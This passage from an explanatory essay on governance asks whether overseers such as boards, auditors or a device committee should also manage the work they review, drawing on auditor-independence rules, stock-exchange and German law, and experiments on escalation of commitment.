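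Private-equity directors also began with better information. Before buying a company, a private-equity firm investigates it in detail and writes a business plan, so its directors know the company well by their first board meeting. Nine in ten interviewees said their introduction to a private-equity company was of high quality, but only a third said so of a listed company.

Private-equity boards also nearly always led strategy, often proposing major moves such as acquisitions, which the executives then carried out. No interviewee described a listed board as leading strategy; these boards "accompanied" the executives in 70% of cases and followed them in the rest. In Fama and Jensen's terms, private-equity directors initiate and ratify many of the same decisions but leave most of the implementation to others. They are more involved than the advisers in Adams and Ferreira's model, but less than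 the device committee would be if it ran the launch.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

Twenty interviews are enough to show how experienced directors see the difference, but the scores are opinions and the time figures for private-equity boards are recollections. Some interviewees had sat on these boards as executives, so they were partly rating their own overseers. An executive may value a board's help with strategy without knowing whether the board would notice if he hid something. Nobody compared the ratings with a record of the faults the boards had caught or missed.

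The authors also had inside knowledge of the industry. Acharya was academic director of a private-equity institute at London Business School, Kehoe had founded the European private-equity practice of the consultancy McKinsey, and Reyner was a partner at a firm that recruits directors and advises boards. Their experience probably helped them find interviewees and ask good questions, but it gave them reasons to think well of private equity or to recommend changes to listed boards.

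A larger difficulty is that private-equity directors represent owners and usually have their own money at stake, so they gain if the company sells for more and lose if they tolerate a weak executive. At FTSE 100 companies, directors other than the executives and chairman held 0.01% of the shares on average, and received a basic fee of just over £50,000. The British governance code discouraged paying them for performance, to protect their independence.

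Private-equity directors bear some of the loss from their own mistakes, so their success with a double role is roughly what we would expect from Fama and Jensen's theory. We can infer little from it about charity trustees or government inspectors, who own no part of what they oversee. Interviewees disagreed about the importance of ownership, which about 35% called critical to a board's effectiveness, 30% called important but not critical, and 35% thought only somewhat helpful.

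Gilson and Gordon would bring both private equity's involvement and its incentives to the boards of listed companies. Under their proposal, as the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2019) describes it, a listed company would keep its existing directors and add a "Strategy Review Committee" of new ones. The new directors would serve for a limited term, see all confidential information, have analysts to help them and receive pay tied to the long-term share price. The existing directors would still provide oversight with more distance from the strategy. In *How public-company boards can thrive by adopting private equity practices*, McKinsey also urges listed boards to borrow from private equity.

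### Whether involved overseers use what they learn

Critics may accept that involvement gives overseers more information but doubt that they will use it against people they work with. In Smith School of Business' *Two Minds on CEO Pay*, a researcher says that directors who set executive pay need to be close to the chief executive to learn what he is really doing, but sometimes need the courage to go against his interests to act on what they learn. A committee member who hears about the sensor from an engineer she likes may agree to give the team another month out of loyalty and because she shares the blame, as supporters of a ban fear. Patients would then be no safer than if she had never heard about it.

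Defenders reply that overseers can act on a fault only if they know about it. They add that private-equity directors do act. Acharya and colleagues describe them as quick to replace senior executives who perform badly. In a sample of 66 British deals, the new owners replaced 39% of chief executives before the purchase closed or within the first 100 days.

Close contact with a company may also help directors judge its executives more fairly. Research by Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist, which the trade body UK Private Capital summarises in *Corporate Governance & Management Practices*, suggests that private-equity investors judge a chief executive's competence partly on "soft" information that does not appear in the accounts. Directors with that information should be better able to tell whether poor results are due to incompetence or bad luck.

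The early dismissals are weak evidence against the critics, because the directors had barely begun to work with the people they dismissed. A better example comes from search funds, investment vehicles that buy an existing business and install a chief executive, often a recent business-school graduate. Their directors own shares and advise the executive they chose. They still sometimes have to dismiss him, according to A.J. Wasserstein, who teaches a course on these funds at Yale and spoke to Corporate Board Member for *Is Board Independence Overrated?*. His account shows that close involvement does not always prevent directors from acting, but it does not show how often they wait too long.

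Dismissals are also an imperfect sign of good oversight. *CEO Turnover in LBOs* (2022), a study of companies that private-equity firms took off the stock market, notes that researchers have traditionally taken high turnover as a sign of an effective board, but that recent work raises the possibility that boards dismiss executives for the wrong reasons. If directors wrote a strategy that is now failing, they might blame the chief executive who carried it out. Private-equity directors have a financial reason to admit that the strategy is at fault, because keeping a bad one lowers the price they will get for the company. The device committee's members own no shares, so they would have no such reason if they had run the launch.

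## The case for limits and safeguards instead of a ban

People who favor limits over a ban accept that a double role can help an overseer see faults but can also make her slower to act on them. They expect the balance between the two to depend on which duty she takes on, how long she keeps it and who reviews the result.

On this view, the device committee's answer to the chief executive's request should depend on which duties it would take on, for how long, and with what safeguards. Booking a trade fair carries little risk because the committee will never have to rule on it, but choosing the battery supplier carries more because the committee must later decide whether the batteries are safe. The committee would have fewer such choices to defend after six weeks in charge than after a year, and somebody else could give the final approval.

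### Seeing a fault and acting on it

An overseer's chance of stopping a fault is her chance of noticing it multiplied by her chance of acting once she has noticed it. The inputs in this table are invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | Chance of seeing the fault | Chance of then acting | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant body | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Involved body | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
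| Involved body whose findings go to a separate reviewer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Out of 100 faults, the distant body sees 50 and stops 45. The involved body sees 80 but stops only 40, because it lets half of them pass. To match the distant body, it would have to act on 45 of the 80, a share of about 0.56. With these inputs, involvement stops more faults as long as an overseer's readiness to act doesn't fall from 0.9 to below about 0.56. Someone should favour involvement over distance only if they expect a smaller fall than that.

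The separate reviewer gives the best result, but the table assumes that the involved overseer passes on everything she sees. If she passes on only a fraction *p*, the chance of stopping a fault is 0.8 × *p* × 0.8, or 0.64*p*. This is higher than the distant body's chance only if *p* is above about 0.7. The charity trustee who overpaid for the roof might leave the overcharge out of his report, and the reviewer would then never judge it. A reviewer is more effective if she can also question the staff and read the records herself.

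The choice of duty matters because people may find it easier to act on other people's mistakes than on their own. Suppose the involved body acts on 0.7 of the faults its staff cause and 0.3 of those it causes itself. If half the faults are its own, it acts on 0.5 of them overall and stops 0.40 of all faults, as in the table. If only a quarter are its own, it acts on 0.6 and stops 0.48, which is more than the distant body stops. An overseer who works beside the engineers without making their decisions might learn nearly as much as one who directs them, and have less of her own work to judge.

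This arithmetic leaves out false alarms, treats all faults as equally serious and assumes that the number of faults is fixed, although an overseer who manages badly would add more. She might also miss faults elsewhere while she is busy with the launch, so the figures overstate the benefit of involvement if management work takes up much of her time.

### What auditors may do for the organisations they check

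An accounting firm that audits a company could also keep its books, value its property or help to run it, so regulators have had to decide in detail which extra work an auditor may do. The main rule for companies with publicly traded shares in America is Rule 2-01 of the federal securities regulator, the SEC (2021). The SEC first considers whether an arrangement gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest, or has the auditor check its own work, act as the client's management or employee, or advocate for the client.

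The SEC is stricter about auditors taking on management duties than about services that could lead them to review their own work. An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial software or value its assets, unless it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not be audited. This exception makes sense if the concern is self-review, because the auditor would never have to check that work. The ban on management functions has no such exception. An auditor may not act as a client's director, officer or employee, "temporarily or permanently", and may not make decisions or supervise staff for the client. Because the ban covers even decisions that would never be audited, it also guards against auditors becoming loyal to the client or sharing blame for its decisions.

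Auditors who do no management work can still grow too close to a client, so the SEC limits how long a partner can lead an audit. The lead partner must step down after five years in a row and wait another five before leading it again. Small firms may not have enough partners for this, so the SEC accepts outside review instead of a time limit for firms with fewer than ten partners and fewer than five listed clients. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, must review the audits in question at least every three years.

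The rule also covers people who move from management to auditing. When a client's former officer joins the audit firm, he must stay out of the audit of any period in which he worked for the client. The restriction depends on which accounts he could have affected, however long ago he left. He may audit later years, although former colleagues may have helped prepare those accounts.

Auditors of public money in America follow standards written by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Under the *Independence* chapter, they are asked to identify threats to their independence, judge how serious the threats are and apply safeguards. One is the self-review threat, as when an auditor reports on a control system she designed. Another is the management participation threat, which comes from taking on management's role, for instance by supervising the organisation's employees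 or serving as a voting member of its board.

Auditors can often reduce a self-review threat enough to continue. They can keep the people who did the earlier work off the audit team, ask an uninvolved auditor to review that work, or have another audit organisation redo it. When managers ask for the extra service, they must appoint someone with suitable skill to oversee it and must accept responsibility for the results. If they have no such person, or lack the time or desire to do this, the auditor must conclude that her independence is impaired. This requirement addresses the auditor's lack of a superior, because someone in management still oversees the service she provides.

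GAO, however, holds that when auditors take on management responsibilities, "no safeguards could reduce" the threats to their independence "to an acceptable level". These responsibilities include accepting responsibility for managing a project, which is what the chief executive asked the device committee to do. An earlier amendment to GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* set much the same rule. It barred auditors from taking part in management and from auditing their own work, but allowed other services with safeguards such as separate staff.

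An auditor conducting a performance audit, which examines how well a programme works, may still provide an otherwise prohibited service if it is unrelated to the subject of the audit. This resembles Fama and Jensen's view that the same person may manage some decisions and control others.

Internal auditors work for the organisation they check, so they are more likely than outsiders to have managed part of it. The Institute of Internal Auditors, their professional body, presumes that auditors' objectivity is impaired if they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. A colleague may audit the activity during that time. The rule is now part of Standard 2.2, which took over the requirements of the older Standard 1130, according to Wolters Kluwer (2024). The delay gives auditors time to become less attached to their decisions, and by the end of it their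 successors will have made some of the decisions under review. It works less well when auditors share the blame for a problem, because a serious mistake can still embarrass them if it comes to light after two years.

Overall, the rules for auditors support the middle view on work close to management, but they support a ban on management itself. If the device committee were an audit firm, it would have to refuse the launch programme or give up reviewing it.

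### Directors who step in as executives

Stock exchanges are more permissive with directors. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE, 2026) requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. It normally doesn't count directors as independent if the company has employed them in the last three years. This wait reduces the risk that former employees will protect their old colleagues or their own past decisions.

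A director who serves as interim chairman, chief executive or other executive officer is not independent while he holds the job, but he can count as independent again as soon as he leaves it. The exchange also lets the board exclude his pay for that job when it applies a separate $120,000 limit on payments to independent directors. The board must still find that he has no material relationship with the company.

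The exception makes it easier for a company to fill a sudden vacancy with someone who already knows the business. A director might refuse to help if he would lose his place on the audit committee for three years. However, the exception does little to stop directors from reviewing their own decisions. An interim chief executive could approve a factory in March, return to the board in June and help judge it in September. The exception also covers only executive officers, so a director who spent two months as an ordinary employee in charge of a small project would apparently have to wait three years, even though one who had run the whole company would not.

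Nasdaq, the other large American exchange, deals with self-review more directly in one area. Securities Law Blog's *Drill Down On NASDAQ Audit Committee Requirements* (2019) explains that an interim officer who signed or certified the company's accounts cannot join the audit committee for three years, even as a non-voting member. The committee oversees financial reporting, so without this rule the officer might help to check accounts he had vouched for.

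Auditors and directors are probably treated differently for practical reasons. A company can usually hire another firm instead of its auditor to help with its accounts, but if its chief executive dies, only a few people may be able to take over immediately. When a director steps in, the other board members can also still oversee them. These are good reasons to let one director step in, but they do not apply if the whole oversight body takes over, as the device committee would.

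### Why German law suspends the overseer

German law has a similar exception for emergencies, with stricter conditions. Section 105 of the Stock Corporation Act bars anyone from sitting on the management board and the supervisory board at the same time. But under section 105(2), the supervisory board may appoint one of its members to stand in for a manager who is absent or unable to work. It must fix the period in advance, up to a maximum of one year including extensions. The member may not act as a supervisor during that period.

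Suppose the device company is German and its launch executive sat on the management board. When she resigns, one of the three committee members, who already knows the device, could take over her job until the end of the year. The stand-in would have no vote on the launch. The other two members, who had not run the programme, would keep their right to approve the launch.

The suspension prevents the member from managing and supervising at the same time, and it leaves a working supervisory board above her. But Section 105(2) sets no waiting period before she resumes supervising, so she may soon have to judge events she helped to bring about. Her colleagues would outnumber her, but they might hesitate to criticise her in her presence.

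Section 100(2) normally requires ordinary managers who leave a listed company's management board to wait two years before joining its supervisory board. The wait is meant for people such as a retiring chief executive, who might defend his old strategy or make it hard for his successor to change it. Shareholders with more than 25% of the votes can propose him for election sooner. Large owners can therefore decide that his knowledge is worth the risk, although smaller shareholders may disagree.

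### Whether the limits hold

Critics expect that temporary duties will become permanent and that safeguards will be followed only on paper. The duties could plausibly become permanent, because the chief executive has less reason to look for a new launch executive while the device committee runs the launch. If the post is still empty in December, extending the arrangement by three months will seem easier than bringing in someone new halfway through the work.

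Organisations can also widen exceptions once they have them and leave temporary arrangements in place for decades. The New York exchange's exception at first covered only interim chairmen and chief executives. The exchange then proposed extending it to every interim executive officer (Federal Register, 2004), and the current rule includes them all. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board adopted some of its ethics rules on a temporary basis more than twenty years ago, and in May 2026 an SEC official was still urging it to reconsider them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). Neither example shows that an interim executive stayed too long.

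A firm end date partly addresses the problem. The German limit includes extensions, so a supervisory board cannot keep a member in management beyond it by renewing the appointment. The New York exchange sets no maximum for an interim post, so companies have more room to decide how long "interim" lasts.

But even if the overseer's time in the job is limited, her decisions can matter for much longer. GAO gives the example of auditors who design an accounting system that the organisation expects to use for many years. The auditors may finish the work in a few months, but people could doubt their independence in every later audit that covers the system. The device company has the same problem if it ships the committee's chosen battery for five years, because a 12-month cooling-off period would end while patients were still using it. It would be safer to bar the committee members from reviewing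 the battery for as long as the company sells it, and let them return to other matters sooner.

The complaint about paperwork applies best to safeguards that overseers administer themselves. Under GAO's test, auditors must judge for themselves whether a hypothetical reasonable and informed third party would probably consider them independent. They must also document the threat and the safeguards they applied, which leaves a record for others to inspect but does not prove that the safeguards worked. Similarly, the New York Stock Exchange asks boards to judge the independence of their own members.

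Under GAO's standards, an auditor who prepares an organisation's financial statements in full from its accounting records creates a significant threat to her independence, but she may still do so if she documents the threat and applies safeguards. In a submission published by the Town of Los Gatos, California, critics told the town council that it and the public needed more disclosure to understand the "self-audit" concerns this raised. They complained that people who relied on the audit could not properly weigh the risk. The submission does not establish that the accounts contained an error.

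In the earlier arithmetic, the benefit of a separate reviewer depends on his diligence. If he acts on only half the faults that reach him, the chance of stopping a fault falls from 0.64 to 0.40, the same as with no reviewer. He has to act on more than about 56% of them to do better than a distant body. A reviewer chosen by the overseer, or given one afternoon to read a long file, may not manage that. Experiments are needed to find out whether audit safeguards work in practice.

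Supporters of the middle view can reply that bans come under pressure too. Congress, for example, has made exceptions to the ban on inspectors general taking part in programmes. The rules for auditors also cause problems that lead companies to ask for changes. In June 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, described a presentation in which a company's chairman and an audit committee member said that independence restrictions left them with no choice of auditor. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that Hohl denied any plan to weaken the rules but said his office was reviewing whether they still suited the market. A ban with no exceptions may be hard to keep if it regularly leaves companies without someone they need.

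The objection is therefore strongest against loose safeguards. The device company could answer much of it by letting one committee member run the launch until a fixed date, with no extension. She would leave the committee while she ran the launch and never review the device afterwards. The other two members would keep the right to approve the device, and they could question the engineers and commission outside tests without asking her. But they would still be judging the work of a colleague who would soon rejoin them, and they might find it hard to tell her that the device is not fit to sell.

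## Do people judge their own work more leniently?

Supporters of a ban expect an overseer to go easy on work she helped to do, while people who favour involvement expect her to act on most of what she learns. This disagreement is partly about how people behave, so experiments can help to settle it. Experimenters usually show two groups the same bad news about the same decision, which one group made and the other inherited. If the group that made the decision judges it more kindly, the evidence cannot explain the difference.

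Much of this research concerns escalation of commitment, which means continuing to invest in one's chosen course of action despite worsening results. The device committee would be escalating if it renewed its chosen battery supplier's contract after a run of failed tests that would have led an outsider to cancel it.

### Paying for a choice that is failing

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a financial officer at a struggling company. Some gave $10 million to one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. The others learned that a different officer had already made this choice. All the students then read figures for the next five years, which showed either that the chosen division had recovered and the other had declined further, or the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions, and Staw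 measured how much went to the division that had received the first payment.

Students who had made the first choice themselves gave the chosen division more money than students who had inherited the choice. They gave it the most when it was failing, the result that made the study famous. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) put the overall effect of having made the choice at 0.49 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random student who had made the choice would give more than a random student who had inherited it about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

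Dhanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 American adults recruited online in 2018. The table gives the average amount, out of $20 million, that participants put into the division chosen first.

| Who made the first choice | Division recovered | Division declined further |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | $11.5 million | $8.4 million |
| Another officer | $9.0 million | $7.0 million |

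Participants were again more generous to a division they had chosen, by 0.41 standard deviations overall. The margin of error runs from 0.21 to 0.60, so the effect could be fairly small or larger than Staw's. But bad results made participants give less money, whereas Staw's students had given more. Even participants who had chosen the failing division gave it less than half of the new money. They reacted to the bad results at least as strongly as people who had no part in the choice.

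The right-hand column matters most for oversight, because an overseer's leniency does harm when something has gone wrong. The gap there is $1.4 million, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. This pair is not among the four pairs of groups that Dhanda and colleagues list as reliably different. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that people generally favour their own choices than that they are lenient towards their own failures.

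Another replication, by Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021), found no effect. They gave the same task to 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it first. The sample was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations. Only 40 participants split the money equally, which could be a sign of careless answering, and excluding them made almost no difference.

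The American and Polish results probably differ by more than chance would explain. One possible reason is that Staw asked students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues dropped this step, partly because writing about a choice also helps people remember it, whereas Dhanda and colleagues describe their procedure as identical to Staw's. If the written justification matters, that is relevant to oversight bodies, because the device committee would normally record in its minutes why it picked a supplier. However, the Polish participants also differed from the Americans in language and were mostly under 27, and neither experiment can separate these explanations.

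A second experiment by Dhanda and colleagues also weakens the case for the theory. They asked 568 Americans to imagine waiting for a bus with two friends and holding a $10 bet that it would arrive soon, which they had either made themselves or taken over from a friend. In 2007 Wong and Kwong had found that Hong Kong students were much more willing to continue with a bet they had made themselves, by 0.81 standard deviations. In the American replication, who had made the bet hardly affected people's willingness to continue.

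Other attempts have also given mixed results. Białek and colleagues list earlier studies in which escalation appeared in simulated management decisions but not in marketing ones, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists as mixed the outcome of a 2022 paper by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), pooled earlier research to compare the many proposed causes. However, it came out well before the two replications, and pooling tends to exaggerate an effect when researchers publish successes more readily than failures.

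Even if the result were perfectly repeatable, it might not apply to a board. Staw's students worked alone for a short time with imaginary money. A member of the device committee would have colleagues to answer to, months of work already done and patients who might be hurt. Any of these could make her stricter or more lenient than a student.

### Defending a choice or simply preferring it

Staw's explanation was self-justification. People want to believe that they decide well, so they look for reasons to think a failing choice will recover. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey offer a different explanation in *Preference-based escalation*. People who choose a division usually think it is the better one, whereas only some of those who inherit the choice would have made it themselves. The people who chose the division could therefore give it more money on average even if nobody is defending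 a past decision.

Suppose people who favour consumer products would give the consumer products division $9 million after a bad year, and people who favour industrial products would give it $5 million. Everyone who chose consumer products favours it, so that group gives an average of $9 million. If the people who inherited the choice are evenly split between the two preferences, they give an average of $7 million. The two groups would differ by $2 million, even though each person gave what they would have given if someone else had made the first choice.

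Under either account, overseers who made a choice will judge it more leniently than overseers who did not. The right replacement depends on which account is correct. If self-justification is the cause, the device company can give the battery review to anyone who did not choose the supplier. If preference is the cause, the new reviewer's opinion of the supplier at the time also matters, because a director who had no part in the launch but always believed in that supplier might interpret the failed tests as leniently as the committee would.

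An outsider may also be lenient. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility for a decision contributed to escalation but was not necessary for it. Taking the review away from the committee should therefore reduce the problem but may not eliminate it.

### Rating people one has chosen

Decisions about staff are closer to what overseers do, because a supervisor often evaluates someone she helped to appoint. In *Performance Evaluation in a Dynamic Context* (Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman, 1982), 298 business majors played a vice president at a retail company. Some promoted one of three candidates to manage a store, and the rest were told that a predecessor had chosen the manager. All of them then saw figures suggesting that the new manager was doing badly. Those who had chosen the manager proposed larger pay rises,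 saw more potential in the manager, and forecast higher sales and profits than the rest did.

The forecasts are particularly relevant to oversight because a forecast is a statement about what will happen, whereas a generous pay rise might be a matter of kindness or politeness. The participants who had promoted the manager seem to have read the same poor figures as a less serious warning. If overseers do the same, asking them to be honest will not help much, because they will already be reporting what they believe.

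Schoorman followed this up in 1988 with real supervisors in a large public organisation. According to *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015), he found that supervisors rated employees they had helped to hire and had wanted above those they had played no part in hiring. They rated employees hired against their advice below those they had played no part in hiring, although this effect was weaker.

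Of these studies, Schoorman's comes closest to the situation of an oversight body, because the supervisors knew the people they were judging and worked in the same organisation. It is also harder to interpret than a laboratory experiment. The supervisors may have been good at spotting talent, so that the people they wanted really did do better, or they may have given those people more help or easier work. Schoorman had no outside assessment of the employees to rule out these explanations.

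*Bias in Performance Ratings* (2008) addresses part of this difficulty with a laboratory experiment. In one session, 210 participants chose between two candidates for a sales job. In another, they rated the work of the candidate they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or a third person whose application they had never seen. They rated the chosen candidate too generously, but the study found no sign that they rated the rejected one too harshly.

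Angelovski and colleagues added an outside standard. Each session of their experiment had five managers, who each recommended one job candidate. Each manager then had three employees: the one she had recommended, one she had passed over, and one who had been hers from the start. The employees read a two-page business case and answered two questions about it. Their managers and three experts who had no connection with the hiring rated the answers, so the researchers could measure how far each manager's rating differed from the experts' ratings.

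The managers were biased in all four versions of the experiment. In some versions they were too kind to the employee they had recommended, and in others they were too harsh on the one they had passed over. Managers who were good at the task themselves were more biased, and the authors suspect that overconfidence is the reason. If so, choosing overseers for their expertise would not prevent this bias and could make it slightly worse.

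Someone who opposed a decision may judge its results too harshly, which complicates the choice of a reviewer. Suppose one member of the device committee had voted against the battery supplier and lost. If she reviewed the failed tests, she would have no reason to defend the choice, but she would have a reason to want it to fail. She might call for a recall over three overheated batteries that an uninvolved engineer would attribute to chance. Evidence for such harshness is weaker than evidence for leniency, but it favours a reviewer who took neither side.

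### Choosing is different from running

Participants in these studies chose a division or an employee and later judged it, but none had to carry out the decision. A student who put $10 million into consumer products, for example, did not have to run that division. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the participants' role was closer to ratification than to implementation.

The findings therefore apply even to oversight bodies that do no management. Eisenberg's monitoring board chooses a chief executive and later judges the results, which puts it in much the same position as Schoorman's supervisors. A German supervisory board that has consented to a purchase is in a similar position. If the bias is a good reason to keep overseers out of management, it is also a reason to worry about the approval rights that supporters of a ban would let them keep.

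Running a project could strengthen the bias. The device committee would make dozens of choices during the year, so it would have more work to defend than if it had only cast a single vote. But running the project could also weaken the bias. A committee member who visits the supplier every week might notice the first sign of trouble and change her mind in April, so that she has nothing to defend in October.

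A direct test would have three groups judge the results of a plan. The first would have approved a plan somebody else wrote, the second would have written a plan and carried it out, and the third would see only the results. If the second group judged the results much more leniently than the first, that would support a special rule against management duties. If the two groups were equally lenient, it would make more sense to bar people from reviewing any decision they approved or made, whatever their role at the time.

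### Why an auditor's fees are a weaker test

Audit firms often sell other services to the companies they check, so a researcher can compare companies that pay their auditor large sums for other work with companies that pay little, and see whose accounts later turn out to be wrong. This comparison gives limited evidence about whether professionals judge their own work more leniently, because it mostly measures something other than self-review.

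Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million from one client for tax advice that hardly affects the accounts, and $50,000 from another, privately owned client for designing the system that records its inventory. Only the second client's audit requires the firm to check its own design. A large fee can make an auditor dependent on management because it fears losing the client, but the size of the fee is a poor guide to whether the auditor made any of the decisions under review.

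Fees are even weaker evidence about the effects of management duties. American rules forbid the auditors of listed companies from making decisions for their clients, so the services they may lawfully sell exclude what the device committee has been asked to do. Even if companies that paid high fees had perfectly sound accounts, this would not show that an auditor could safely run part of the business.

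The comparison has other problems. Companies that buy a lot of advice tend to be complicated, and complicated accounts are easier to get wrong whoever audits them. Advisory work may also teach the auditor something about the company that improves the audit, which could hide a loss of objectivity. Finally, researchers can count only the errors that somebody eventually found, and a lenient auditor's mistakes may be less likely to be found.

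A better test would give all the auditors the same records, with the same planted faults, but first tell half the auditors that they had designed the system that produced the records. Because the researcher would know every fault, she could count the ones each group missed.

### Whether colleagues, pay or protection from blame would help

The experiment by Angelovski and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that board members who had no part in a choice will correct the colleague who made it. Employees in the experiment rated one another's answers, and managers rated them too. In three of the four versions, employees whom the manager had neither picked nor passed over favoured the colleague she had recommended and marked down the one she had not. They gave more weight to her hiring decision than to their own reading of the answers.

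This is awkward if one member of the device committee runs the launch and the other two keep the right of approval. The other two would not be defending their own work, but they would know which supplier their colleague had picked and might assume she had good reasons. They could instead look at the test results before learning whose choice they were judging. That would be hard to arrange on a committee of three, but an outside laboratory could do it easily.

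People may also persist with something because someone else put effort into it. Białek and colleagues describe a study in which participants were more likely to go on eating a bland cake if another person had spent time and money on it. They doubt that this explains their own results, since their participants preferred the more successful division. But board members who watched a colleague give up her summer for a launch might well find the launch harder to cancel.

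Angelovski and colleagues also tried to make managers more careful. In some versions the managers had a financial stake in the outcome, and in another they first did the employees' task themselves. Both changes made them less lenient with the people they had recommended and with those they had passed over. Their ratings were still biased, but instead of being too kind to the first group, they were now too harsh on the second. So incentives can make an overseer stricter overall without stopping her from favouring her own choices.

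A more promising approach is to reduce what people lose by admitting a mistake. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of getting people to respond to evidence about a losing project in *Deescalation Strategies*, and making bad outcomes less threatening was among the most effective. The charity trustee who overpaid for the roof might report the overcharge sooner if the other trustees had promised not to remove him for an honest account. Because they also need to be able to remove someone who is careless with money, they could limit the promise to mistakes that he reports himself within, say, a month.

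It is harder to say whether professional rules reduce the bias, because none of these experiments tested inspectors, auditors or directors working under a duty of independence. Schoorman's supervisors filled in a formal appraisal of actual performance and still favoured the people they had wanted to hire, which suggests that a standard form is not enough to prevent the bias. A trained auditor who expects somebody to inspect her files might do better, but experiments on students and supervisors cannot show whether she would.

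### How much leniency would matter

The experiments make it likely that people judge what they have chosen somewhat more leniently. The evidence is more consistent for employees than for investments, where one careful replication found an effect and another found none. It doesn't show that everyone has the bias, but the device committee would be wrong to assume that its members are free of it.

A rough calculation can show the effect of a bias this size. It assumes that the apparent seriousness of faults follows a bell curve, and that overseers act on any fault that looks serious enough. In the earlier example, a distant body acts on 90% of the faults it sees. If making a choice causes its faults to look 0.41 standard deviations less serious to overseers, as the American replication might suggest, they would act on about 81%. With a bias of about 0.2 standard deviations, the simple average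 of the American and Polish results, they would act on about 86%.

The distant body in that example sees 50 faults out of 100 and stops 45. Overseers who act on 81% of the faults they see would need to see 56 to stop as many, and involvement in the work might easily help them see six more. An involved body that sees 80 faults would do worse than the distant one only if it acted on fewer than about 56% of them, which would take a bias of roughly 1.1 standard deviations. Even the large effect that Wong and Kwong first reported was smaller.

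Based on these figures, self-review alone is a weak argument for a complete ban. But the experiments tested how people divide a budget, and we can only guess whether the results apply to reporting a fault. The participants also had very little to lose. They did not share the blame for an injury or feel loyal to people they had worked beside for a year, and either of these could add to the bias.

An average can also obscure the most serious cases. Suppose the device committee promptly reports nine small faults in its own programme, such as late deliveries and a misprinted label, but persuades itself not to report the tenth, a battery that can burn a patient. It would have acted on 90% of the faults it saw, the same rate as the distant body.

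## What studies of company boards show

Unlike an experiment, which can isolate one person's judgement of one decision, a study of company boards can show how a board behaves over several years with real money at stake. Few of these studies measure directors taking on management duties, however. Most measure formal independence or the time directors spend on monitoring, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether boards oversee managers better when they stay out of the managers' work or when they are closely involved in it.

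Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because companies choose their own directors and decide how much to involve them. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies are in trouble, and boards step in to help at 15 of the troubled companies and 8 of the healthy ones. Troubled companies earn 2% on their assets and healthy ones earn 10%, whatever their boards do. The 23 companies with involved boards would earn about 4.8% on average, and the other 77 about 9.5%. A researcher who compared the two groups might conclude that involvement halves profits, although in this example it has no effect. This is reverse causation, because poor results lead to involvement rather than the other way around.

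### What boards do in their meetings

In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) used minutes rather than interviews with directors, whose answers depend on their memories and their opinion of themselves. The minutes came from eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. They recorded what everyone said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, covering one year for each company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv sorted 2,459 decisions and updates by subject and noted whether the board had gone along with management.

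On average, 67% of the issues boards discussed were supervisory, such as audits, contracts and financial reports. About six in ten were updates that required no decision. When directors had to decide, managers gave them more than one option only 1% of the time. Directors rejected all or part of management's proposal in about 2.5% of cases overall and in 1% of cases on business matters.

These figures understate how active the boards were. They took the initiative on 8.1% of issues and asked for further information on 8%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive's wishes. Some initiatives were small, such as revising the details of a lease before approving it, while in others the board wrote a new policy. The boards mostly approved proposals and sometimes initiated their own, which is far from what the device committee would do if it ran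 the launch.

The split between supervisory and managerial work depends on how the researchers defined it. They counted hiring and firing executives as managerial, whereas Eisenberg considered it central to monitoring. They also gave every issue equal weight, so approving the minutes counted as much as approving the annual budget.

Managers may have proposed only what they expected the board to accept, so the low rate of rejection does not prove that directors were too lenient. Two budget disputes show how little can be learned from a vote. Both boards wanted large cuts. One told its chief executive to draw up a new budget. The other approved the original figures after its chief executive said he regarded the board's interference as close to a vote of no confidence. The law barred both executives from sitting on their boards, so the boards had the same formal separation from management, but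 only one insisted on a new budget.

In another case, a young chief executive found new projects well but ran the company badly. As the operating figures got worse, he stopped reporting them to the board. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person, and some of them told him so. He found a job elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. The case supports the worry that managers withhold bad news, but it also shows directors eventually acting without having managed the company themselves. At least two of the four departures in the sample were forced, though they may have looked voluntary. Researchers who count dismissals from public announcements will therefore miss some cases in which a board did its job.

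Ministers appointed these directors, who earned only $185 to $350 a meeting, and the minutes leave out private conversations. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach still think that listed companies' boards behave much the same way, because directors of those companies described similar behaviour in interviews. The figures above describe what boards do, not how it affects performance, so reverse causation is not a concern.

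### What formal independence changes

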